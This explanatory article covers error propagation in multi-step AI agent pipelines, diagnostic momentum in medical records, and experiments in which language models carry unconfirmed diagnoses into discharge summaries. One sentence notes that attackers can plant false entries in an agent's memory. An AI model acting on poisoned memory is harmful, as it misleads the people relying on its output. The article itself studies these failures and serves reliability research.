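# How upstream errors propagate through multi-step AI agent pipelines

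## Agent pipelines and how a step inherits an error

An AI agent pipeline is a series of steps, each done by a language model or a software tool, in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. An *agent* here is a language model that works on an assigned task over one or more steps, often with tools such as web search or a database. A *handoff* is where one step's output becomes another step's input. Earlier steps are *upstream* of a given step, and later steps are *downstream* of it. An *inherited claim* is a statement that a step receives from upstream and did not establish itself.

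Suppose a firm builds a pipeline of four agents to write a short report on a manufacturer's finances. A researcher extracts figures from the manufacturer's filings, an analyst computes growth rates from them, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer reads the draft. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) follow one wrong number through such a pipeline, which they also tested on real filings. The researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% rise over the previous year. The writer then states that Boeing faces rising costs because of supply-chain disruption. The reviewer approves the draft because it is internally consistent, which is all the reviewer can check without the source documents.

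After the researcher's mistake, every agent in this example followed its instructions, and nobody attacked the system. Ordinary mistakes are enough to trigger the same weakness that an attacker exploits by planting a false entry in an agent's memory. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues agent failures drawn from 55 studies, lists poisoned memory alongside memory that is merely outdated.

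*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from dependable computing to the stages of such a case. A *fault* is a possible cause, here the researcher's misreading of a table. An *error* is a deviation in the system's state, here the $71.2 billion in the notes. A *failure* is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver, and it occurs only when the report goes out. Until then, some step could still remove the error.

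### Fresh, inherited and corrected errors

If the analyst receives a correct figure and miscalculates, it makes a *fresh error*. If it receives the incorrect figure of $71.2 billion and correctly computes a growth rate from it, it passes on an *inherited error*, which more careful arithmetic would not have prevented. If it opens the filing, finds $63.1 billion and uses that instead of the researcher's number, it makes a *correction*. An *override* occurs when the analyst would have got the figure right on its own but drops it because the researcher's notes give a different one.

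A running total shows the difference between fresh and inherited errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to the total so far. A mistake in the twelfth turn throws off the totals that follow, even if the model does every later lookup and addition correctly. The researchers therefore kept two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of turns that update the total correctly from whatever total they started with, so it counts only fresh errors. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they first tested without written-out reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

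In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They sorted 6,967 mistakes, all from the software and computer-use runs, into *root* faults, which the agent originates, and *cascades*, which follow from an earlier mistake by the agent. Root faults made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Reasoning errors were mostly root faults (69%), while invalid commands and other faulty actions were mostly cascades (35% were root faults). A language model classified the mistakes, and a second one agreed with it only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

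A cascade in this sense is still a wrong step, unlike the analyst's division. Rahman and colleagues told annotators to mark a step wrong only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time, so a step that follows correctly from a false premise can count as correct. This is why 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, and why checking only the last step would miss most of these failures.

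### The usual arithmetic

The standard warning about long pipelines is that the chance of an error-free run shrinks with every step, because the per-step success rates multiply. If each step is right 95% of the time, ten steps are all right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After a hundred steps, the probability is 0.6%. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that, with accuracy *p* per step, the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 95% accuracy, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at the fourteenth step. At 99%, it does so at the sixty-ninth, so four more percentage points of accuracy allow a pipeline roughly five times as long.

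The multiplication assumes that a step's accuracy is constant, regardless of what happened before, and that errors are never corrected, so a single error makes the run fail. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly.

Errors were not independent in the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that clustered errors can make the true success rate higher or lower than multiplying the steps' success rates would predict. If the software figures hold at every step, about 4.8% of steps will be wrong over a long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave 61% of ten-step runs clean, whereas clustered errors would leave 72% clean because they are concentrated in fewer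 runs, with more errors in each.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Across ten models, average success dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the fall was steeper than independence predicts, and the paper proposes that agents persist in an error once they have made it. Persistence alone cannot explain the steeper fall, because it does not affect whether an agent makes a first mistake. Either new errors become more likely in longer tasks or repairs become rarer. The decline also stopped after long tasks, with average success at 50.5% on those and 52.1% on very long ones.

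Earlier errors may cause later ones, or both may come from a hard stretch of the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the models' history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy at the hundredth turn. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model, without fitted values, in which every earlier error adds a little to the next step's chance of failing, so that chance grows by a constant factor per step. However, the planted errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering, so some of the jump that Rahman and colleagues measured probably reflects obstacles that cause several steps in a row to fail. Even a model that is unaffected in this way can pass on an earlier error, because adding correctly to a wrong total still gives a wrong total.

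The assumption that nothing repairs an error has less indirect support than it once seemed to have. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) showed that success rates published by the evaluation organisation METR for tasks of different lengths roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord read the fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he withdrew the claim of a constant rate and concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

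Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate changes within a task or only the mix of surviving tasks changes. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, then after thirty minutes nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. The average failure rate has dropped from 5.5% to about 1.5% a minute, although it never changed on any task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied that test to METR's data, five leading models in one release showed signs of a failure rate that rises within a task, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Success rates by task length are therefore weak evidence for or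 against repair.

### Adding correction

A model with two numbers is enough to show what repair is worth. It is an illustration with chosen values, and no measurement stands behind them. Let *q* be the chance that a step makes a fresh error when its input was right, and *c* the chance that a step corrects an error it has inherited. If *e*(*n*) is the chance that the output of step *n* is wrong, then

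*e*(*n*+1) = *e*(*n*)(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*(*n*))*q*

The left-hand product covers errors that arrive and survive the step, and the right-hand product covers errors that the step creates. If the first input is correct, *e*(0) = 0. With *q* = 0.05 and *c* = 0, the formula reduces to the usual multiplication, and about 40% of outputs are wrong after ten steps. Raising *c* to 0.3 still leaves 5% wrong after the first step. After the second step 8.25% are wrong, made up of 3.5% that survive from the first step and 4.75% that are new. The growth then slows, and about 14% are wrong after ten steps.

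| Share of outputs wrong (*q* = 0.05) | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (*c* = 0) | 23% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| *c* = 0.1 | 19% | 27% | 32% | 33% |
| *c* = 0.3 | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Without correction, the share of wrong outputs climbs towards 100% as the pipeline grows. With any correction, it levels off at *q*/(*q* + *c*), where steps remove errors as fast as they make them. This limit depends only on the ratio of the error rate *q* to the correction rate *c*, so in a long pipeline, doubling the correction rate lowers the share of wrong outputs exactly as much as halving the error rate.

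The final output does not show whether a pipeline introduces few errors or corrects them along the way. After ten steps, a pipeline with *q* = 0.015 and no correction has about 14% of its outputs wrong, the same as the pipeline with correction. After twenty steps, the share rises to 26% without correction but stays at 14% with it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and that quite different mixtures of these responses can lead to the same verdict on the final answer. They therefore compare each agent's inputs and outputs with and without a planted error.

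The model leaves out a lot. It holds *c* constant, although the Boeing error changed form at each handoff, from a figure anyone could look up, to a growth rate, to a remark about supply chains. It also counts a correction as one event, when in practice everything that later steps built on the error has to be corrected too.

The per-step correction rate *c* can be estimated from how often agents recover after a first mistake. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one. If an agent has twenty steps left after its mistake, a correction rate of about 2% per step would be enough to produce that figure, so the 0.3 in the table looks too high for agents without outside help. The study's labels for individual steps don't measure *c*. About 60% of steps after a wrong step in software engineering were right, but a step can be right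 by itself and leave the earlier error in place. Agents recovered 72% of the time in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' surroundings, since a failing test or an error message exposes a mistake that the agent's own reasoning missed.

Agents that recognise an inherited error often still fail to recover from it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents took over states left by their own earlier failures, with no warning that anything was wrong. They completed the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the inherited error and in 12.2% of those in which they did not. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but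 no response fully removed the error. Agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false premise. The study shows that a pipeline can flag a problem and still carry the error to the end, but it cannot supply a value for *c*, because a sample of failed runs would contain few if any successful repairs. A language model also did the annotation, with no human check on its agreement.

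Anyone who builds an agent pipeline or decides whether to trust one therefore needs to know what makes a step likely to correct an error it receives. Medical records are a useful comparison. Clinicians have long passed them from reader to reader, often copying earlier notes, and researchers have later counted the errors in them.

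## How unverified diagnoses persist in medical records

Doctors often have to write down a diagnosis before they can confirm it. The next doctor may copy it into a new note. A third may read the diagnosis without knowing how the first arrived at it, and order tests that fit it. Clinicians use the term *diagnostic momentum* when a tentative diagnosis gains acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next, although nobody has added evidence for it.

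*Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (Jackson, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who was at risk of carrying an unverified diagnosis in her records. In April 2026 a 24-year-old woman came to hospital with sudden weakness and tingling in her left leg. Her doctors suspected an immune-related plexopathy, which is damage to the network of nerves that supplies the leg. They gave her steroids, antibodies from donated blood and plasma exchange, without lasting benefit. The specialist hospital that saw her next thought she more likely had functional neurological disorder, a condition in which the nervous system malfunctions without visible damage. Yet it recorded her discharge diagnosis as "suspected plexopathy of the lumbosacral plexus" and mentioned its leading explanation in only one vague line. The rehabilitation unit that received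 her had to work out the diagnosis again, and learned the specialists' view only by contacting them.

Because the rehabilitation unit made a correction, the case is a better example of information lost in a handoff than of diagnostic momentum. The transfer kept the word "suspected" but lost the better explanation. Jackson and colleagues warn that a hospital treating the woman in future may take the plexopathy as established, though they did not observe this. Larger studies provide evidence on how often such errors happen, each covering one stage of the process.

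### Copying

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in medical notes at Penn Medicine, a US health system, were duplicates. The study covered all 104 million notes that staff wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had appeared earlier in the same patient's notes. Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the same author and 45.9% from someone else. Copying from someone else matters more here because the clinician may have no first-hand knowledge of what the text describes.

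The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher. But two authors who use the same template will produce matching text without copying. The duplicated share in four common types of note rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but the method may account for part of that rise because the collection begins in 2015, so its earliest notes had few others to match.

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, found a similar level of repeated text, but a slower rise, at Oregon Health & Science University. They compared each of about a million outpatient notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while the median note grew from 401 to 642 words.

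Much of this repetition came from templates, which insert set phrases and data automatically, rather than from copying and pasting. According to the software's logs, templates supplied 55.9% of the text in the notes in 2018, while note writers typed 29.4% and copied 14.7%. A template can create an unverified claim that nobody copied, for instance by filling in normal results for an examination the doctor did not do.

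Neither study checked whether the repeated text was true, though much of it presumably was, since a patient's surgical history does not change between visits. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined the accuracy of copied text in an intensive care unit. A reviewer compared the copied passages in a random sample of notes, written by trainee doctors in 2022, with medication records, imaging reports, signed orders and similar sources from the preceding 24 hours. The copied text contained 521 errors, found in 149 of the 173 notes (86%).

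Omissions made up 61% of the errors, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, so the 86% figure does not mean that copying put a false statement into that share of the notes. The reviewer saw only the copied text, and some of the missing items may have been in the typed part of the note. For the same reason, the study has no error rate for typed text to compare with the rate for copied text. It also relied on a single reviewer, whose work nobody checked.

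A further 28% of the errors contradicted the record, and 11% were statements that had been true but no longer were. One note still described a plan to stop a heart drug that doctors had since restarted. These outdated statements were the only type of error that became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). The true share of outdated statements may be higher than 11%, because the categories overlap. One note included the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. Grattan and colleagues counted this as a contradiction, but it was probably correct when first written.

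Copied text also appeared in parts of the note that a doctor is supposed to write from direct observation. In 18 of the 173 notes, the description of the physical examination was copied entirely from another author. A later reader cannot tell whether the second doctor examined the patient and agreed with the first, or pasted the text without examining the patient.

### Why clinicians copy

Clinicians know about these risks but copy anyway because it helps them. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one US institution. One senior doctor called the copying tools "a survival mechanism". Interviewees said that starting from the previous note (*copy-forward*) saved time, kept notes in a consistent order and helped a changing hospital team follow the same patient. Some also considered copying more accurate for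 some material. Pasting a radiologist's report preserves its exact wording, whereas retyping or dictating it can introduce mistakes. All the interviewees accepted that copying could make notes less accurate, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text.

Billing adds to the pressure. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026), a study that observed and interviewed surgical teams, a senior surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements". Another had built the standard templates around financial and legal rules, which they described as arbitrary and mostly not clinical.

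Steinkamp and colleagues mainly blame the way records are organised. Each visit and each day in hospital requires a new document, and each author writes a separate one. A fact that remains true for years must therefore be repeated in the latest note, or it will be left in older notes that few people have time to read. Telephone notes, by contrast, contain little repetition, but they have on average only 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about twelve to find 500 words of new information. Steinkamp and colleagues conclude that copying is a rational response to a badly designed system, and that simply banning it would scatter information that clinicians need to see together. Grattan and colleagues cite evidence that banning copy-paste reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not curbed the practice durably.

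Software that drafts notes from the audio of a consultation could reduce the need to copy text from earlier notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports less copied-forward text in emergency notes written with such a tool. The study did not assess whether the notes were accurate, so the tool may have replaced some inherited errors with new ones.

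### What a recorded diagnosis does to the reader

A new reader could still question an old diagnosis that has been copied, but may not always do so. One possible reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly. Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a brief reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits this entry named heart failure, for example by adding its abbreviation to "shortness of breath". All the patients had the diagnosis in their history,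 but those whose entry named it had, on average, had heart failure for longer and more severely, and they had fewer of the recorded risk factors for a clot.

The researchers adjusted for these and other recorded differences and, in effect, compared visits handled by the same doctor. When the entry named heart failure, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits, about a third less often than in other visits (13.4%). The tests they ordered came an average of 90.4 minutes after arrival, compared with 74.9 minutes in other visits. Doctors also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often (78.0% against 71.1%). They diagnosed a clot during 0.08% of the visits with the heart-failure entry and 0.23% of the others.

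Less testing would have been sensible if the nurse's entry had identified patients with a lower risk of clots. To check this, Ly and colleagues also counted clots that any doctor diagnosed within 30 days of the visit. The rates were 1.2% with the entry and 1.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers infer that the entry did not indicate a patient's risk of a clot, and that it was associated with a later diagnosis for some patients who had one.

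This inference assumes that an undetected clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it. The count would miss a clot that dissolved unnoticed or killed the patient without being diagnosed. The difference in emergency diagnoses is also based on very few people. The entry named heart failure in roughly 4,400 visits, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% corresponds to about two diagnosed clots. At the rate seen in the other visits, there would have been about eleven.

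The data also cannot prove that the doctors were reacting to the nurse's words. A patient who blames the breathlessness on heart failure may tell both the nurse and the doctor, and the doctor may be responding to the patient. The nurse may also know that this patient often comes in with heart failure. The data lacked some signs that doctors take into account, such as swollen legs. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. They did not establish whether the delays harmed anyone, and they caution that results may differ for other hospitals and other symptoms.

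The heart-failure entry was accurate, since all these patients had the condition. An upstream message can therefore reduce checking even when it contains no error, because it emphasizes one explanation before the reader has considered others. Ly and colleagues suggest that showing doctors the patient's symptoms first, without a diagnosis, might help.

### Experiments with suggested diagnoses

Researchers can better test whether a suggested diagnosis affects doctors' reasoning by controlling which doctors see which suggestion. For *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues wrote six fictional referral letters to an emergency department. Medical students on hospital placements each read two letters with no suggested diagnosis, two with the correct one and two with a plausible but wrong one. Among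 the 39 students in the main analysis, accuracy averaged 46% with no suggestion, 57% with a correct one and 51% with a wrong one. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in the students' confidence and speed. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

The students listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The average was 1.85 after a letter without a suggestion, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. The students made these lists at the end, when they saw the cases a second time, so the numbers may not reflect what they had in mind while deciding. Considering fewer diagnoses did not make their answers worse in this experiment.

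Doctors further along in their training seem more susceptible, at least under time pressure. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 Dutch hospital doctors in specialist training 75 seconds per case to accept or reject a suggested diagnosis. The doctors accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and, according to the paper's text, 52% of the wrong ones, though the paper's scores imply about 41%.

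A pilot test for that study provides a rough baseline. Fifteen similar doctors worked on the same cases under the same time limit but without suggestions. They correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that the main study later paired with wrong suggestions. Most doctors at this level could apparently solve these cases unaided, yet doctors in the main study endorsed the wrong diagnosis about two times in five. Overrides, in which doctors give up an answer they would otherwise have reached, would produce such a gap. The evidence is only suggestive because the pilot group was small and separate, and naming a diagnosis is a different task from judging one.

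In a study by Van den Berge and colleagues, doctors who had just seen four correct suggestions were no more likely to accept a wrong one than doctors who saw the wrong ones first, though the team had expected a run of correct suggestions to make doctors more trusting. Four cases may be too few to build trust, but there was no sign that a source's recent record changed how closely the doctors examined its next suggestion.

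A later experiment found a much larger gap in doctors' accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect suggestions. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors in specialist training as they read twelve written cases, each with a diagnosis supposedly made by a colleague. The doctors were right 57% of the time when that diagnosis was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Every case included a suggestion, so the 37-point gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

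Comparing only correct and incorrect suggestions can overstate the harm done by the incorrect ones. The 2022 and 2024 experiments both paired ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary) with appendicitis. In 2022, six of twelve students recognised the torsion when the letter suggested it, two of fifteen when the letter suggested appendicitis, and two of twelve when it suggested nothing. In this case, almost all of the gap between the correct and incorrect suggestions came from the help the correct one gave. The numbers are tiny, and the other cases did not all follow this pattern.

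The eye-tracking also showed that when doctors rejected a wrong suggestion and reached the right diagnosis, they spent an average of 6.3 seconds looking at the details that supported that diagnosis, compared with about 4 seconds in the other situations. Doctors' confidence did not indicate who had been misled, averaging 67% among those who gave a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion and 64% among those who overcame it.

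*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with British family doctors, which found no clear evidence that a long list of possible diagnoses widens a doctor's search while a single suggestion narrows it. In the first, 194 doctors made an initial diagnosis in each of two cases and saw a list of about twenty possibilities in one of them. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it. Earlier studies from the same group had found that such lists improved accuracy, so the question remains open.

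Across the three experiments, the doctors' confidence mattered more than the list. The more confident they were in their first diagnosis, the less information they looked for and the less often they changed their minds. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so some of these doctors may have had good reasons to be sure.

### Retesting recorded diagnoses

None of these studies shows how many diagnoses in ordinary records are wrong. Researchers can find out only by retesting patients, which is feasible for diagnoses that an objective test can confirm or rule out, such as penicillin allergy and some lung diseases.

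*Reevaluation of Diagnosis in Adults With Physician-Diagnosed Asthma* (Aaron, Vandemheen and colleagues, 2017) reports on adults in ten Canadian cities whose doctors had diagnosed asthma within the past five years. The researchers recruited participants by dialling random telephone numbers, gradually took them off their daily asthma medicines and tested their breathing repeatedly. Of the 613 people they could assess, 203 (33.1%) did not have asthma at that point. Twelve (2.0%) had a serious heart or lung condition that a doctor had mistaken for asthma.

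Some of the 203 diagnoses may have been correct when doctors made them. I.M. Matters' *Previous asthma diagnosis may no longer be accurate in adults* (2017) notes that the asthma may have gone into remission. An outdated diagnosis can keep a patient on treatment just as a wrong one can. *(Correcting) misdiagnoses of asthma* describes an earlier Canadian study in which researchers excluded asthma in 150 of 540 people with the diagnosis (28%). Of those 150, 109 were still taking asthma medicine.

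Remission is less likely to explain unconfirmed diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a narrowing of the airways that is usually progressive and never fully reversible. Guidelines require doctors to confirm COPD by spirometry, a test of how much air a patient can breathe out and how fast. *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Fiore, Ricci and colleagues, 2023) pooled 39 sets of data on 23,765 people with a clinical diagnosis of COPD. Spirometry did not confirm the disease in 42.0% of them. The share was 45.6% in primary care and 26.1% in hospitals, and varied widely between studies. More than half of the people with unconfirmed diagnoses were receiving treatment for COPD.

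Other work gives lower figures. According to *COPD overdiagnosis in primary care*, a British national audit in 2016 found that the latest spirometry results of a quarter of patients did not fit the diagnosis. In *Exploring the causes of COPD misdiagnosis in primary care*, Patel, Smith and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,458 British patients with a recorded diagnosis of COPD and judged 206 of them (14%) misdiagnosed, with a team of specialists and primary-care staff required to agree on each case. Estimates also depend on the cut-off for a normal result. In seven studies that applied two common cut-offs to the same people, 34.0% of diagnoses were unconfirmed with one and 47.5% with the other. The error rate for COPD labels is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest of these estimates is about one in seven.

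Missing verification explains only part of the problem. In the asthma study by Aaron and colleagues, 43.8% of the people who turned out not to have asthma had their airflow tested when they were first diagnosed, compared with 55.6% of those whose asthma the researchers confirmed. Patel and colleagues attributed 59% of the misdiagnoses in their study to a doctor or nurse misreading a spirometry result, and only 18% to the absence of a test. A record that includes the result of a check is therefore stronger evidence than one that notes only that the check took place.

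*Impact of a Novel Electronic Medical Record–Integrated Electronic Form* (2025) reports that at one primary-care centre, only 31.3% of asthma patients in one group and 23.8% in another met the study's standard for a confirmed diagnosis. The rest may well have had asthma, but someone reading their records could not tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones without testing the patients again.

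### When the contrary evidence is already there

A wrong diagnosis can also stay in a patient's record after a test contradicts it. Darawshy, Abu Rmeileh and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Is the Diagnosis of "Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease"*, studied 233 patients admitted to a Jerusalem hospital with COPD as the main diagnosis. Spirometry confirmed the disease in 44.6% of them. Another 32.6% had never taken the test, and 22.7% had taken it and did not have COPD. Treatment during the stay did not differ between these groups, and the diagnosis stayed on patients' charts after discharge regardless of earlier spirometry results. Similarly, the failed agents that Wang and colleagues examined rarely acted on evidence against an error, even when it had appeared in time.

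Interviews by Patel and colleagues with 21 health professionals suggest one reason unverified diagnoses persist. In British primary care, nurses run most routine reviews of COPD patients and often perform the spirometry. Some nurses saw normal results but did not question the diagnosis because they regarded it as the doctor's decision. Doctors had the authority to change a settled diagnosis, but they had little reason to reopen it and were not looking at the evidence. One doctor said that once a patient has the COPD label, "we sort of forget that there can be other things".

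Specialists reassessed 99 of the misdiagnosed patients in that study and found that 41 had normal spirometry, 40 had asthma, five had scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue, and one had lung cancer.

### Three separate mechanisms

The evidence grouped under the term "diagnostic momentum" comes from different patients at different stages. The retesting studies show that wrong diagnoses persist, but they don't show that copying is the cause, because they did not follow labels from note to note. At least three mechanisms could explain the findings, and they can operate independently.

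Repeating a diagnosis without checking it makes one opinion look like several. Suppose, for illustration, that a diagnosis starts with a 50% chance of being right, and that a doctor who examines the patient is three times as likely to endorse a correct diagnosis as a wrong one. One endorsement raises the probability to 75%, and three independent ones raise it to 96%. If the second and third notes are copies of the first, the probability stays at 75%, but the chart still shows three endorsements. Even an unbiased reader, whether a doctor or a language model, would be misled unless the notes showed which doctors had examined the patient. The copying studies show that the conditions for this mistake are common, though they did not test how readers interpret repeated text.

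One line from a triage nurse may be enough to make a doctor search less for alternatives, even if no one copies the diagnosis from note to note. If the doctor then doesn't order a test, the next reader has no result that could challenge the first explanation. The evidence fairly consistently shows that people search less widely, both in the emergency visits and in the students' shorter lists of diagnoses. It is much less consistent on whether they end up with the wrong answer.

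Information can also go stale without anyone making a mistake. The asthma may have been real when a doctor diagnosed it, and the intensive-care team may have intended to stop the heart drug on the day someone wrote the plan. Checking either statement at the time would have found nothing wrong. A later reader needs to know when someone last confirmed the statement, but copying it into a note with a new date hides when that was.

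## What language models do with unverified claims in medical records

Language models now write some of the notes in medical records, and other models summarize those records. If one model adds a diagnosis without good grounds, a model summarizing the record may leave it out, repeat it with the same caution, or state it as fact.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens to *diagnostic overcalls*, which are possible diagnoses that an AI tool writes down although a clinician would have left them out. For example, a patient may keep asking whether a cancer has returned, and the doctor may note only for that reason that a recurrence is unlikely. A model could take the note to mean that the doctors are seriously considering a recurrence, and list it as a possibility.

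### Adding one unconfirmed diagnosis

The researchers used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. For each admission, they chose a paragraph by a doctor or nurse and a diagnosis that the record did not appear to mention. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reworded the paragraph while keeping its meaning, which produced the control record. Qwen then inserted the diagnosis into the reworded paragraph as an open possibility, for instance as "suspected". Both versions contained AI-written text and differed only in the added diagnosis.

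Another model, the *reader*, received each version and wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. Qwen then checked whether each summary presented the diagnosis as confirmed, presented it as possible, or omitted it. A diagnosis counted as passed on if it appeared in the altered record's summary but not in the control's.

The main reader, Gemma-4-26B, repeated 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Chance could explain the difference. This test used six of the study's seven readers. It left out Qwen, which graded the summaries, because the researchers did not let it grade its own. The last column of the table shows Qwen's rating, from 1 to 5, of the accuracy of each reader's summaries of the original records.

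| Reader | Passed on, related diagnosis | Passed on, unrelated diagnosis | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models with the most accurate summaries passed on the most added diagnoses, and the least accurate model passed on the fewest. This may be because a thorough summary leaves less out. If so, replacing a summariser with a better one could let more unsupported claims through. Six models are too few to settle this, and Llama-4-Scout does not fit the pattern well.

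The main reader also seemed to pass on longer additions more often. When Nemotron wrote the additions instead of Qwen, the main reader passed on only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for Qwen. Among additions of seven to twelve words, the rates for the two models were nearly the same.

No reader stated the added diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of its summaries. However, the instructions told readers to write only from the notes and to hedge findings as the notes did. The experiment does not show how the same models would treat a "suspected" diagnosis without those instructions.

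Many of the additions were also less clearly wrong than the researchers had intended. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader, without knowing which summary came from the altered record, and judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be real overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record. One likely cause is that the researchers had searched each record for the diagnosis by its official name and a list of synonyms, so they could miss a condition that doctors had written under another name or an abbreviation. The rates in the table therefore include both unsupported and reasonable diagnoses.

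The main reader passed on seven of the 14 real overcalls. The clinician judged that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care, even though the summaries called the diagnoses only possible. Liu and colleagues deliberately filled half the sample with cases in which Qwen found that the diagnosis had been passed on, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

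Standard quality scores did not detect the additions. The researchers scored the summaries for similarity to the one written by the patient's own clinician, and had Qwen rate their accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Of 70 comparisons between altered and control records, only two showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both differences were tiny. One extra condition is a small part of a long summary, so it barely changes a score for the whole document. Testers therefore need to check for a particular claim to find out whether a pipeline passes it on.

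### Accumulating AI summaries

In a companion experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes at various points in each record, without adding new diagnoses. The summaries made up as much as half of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text from earlier human-written notes or standard templates in the same places.

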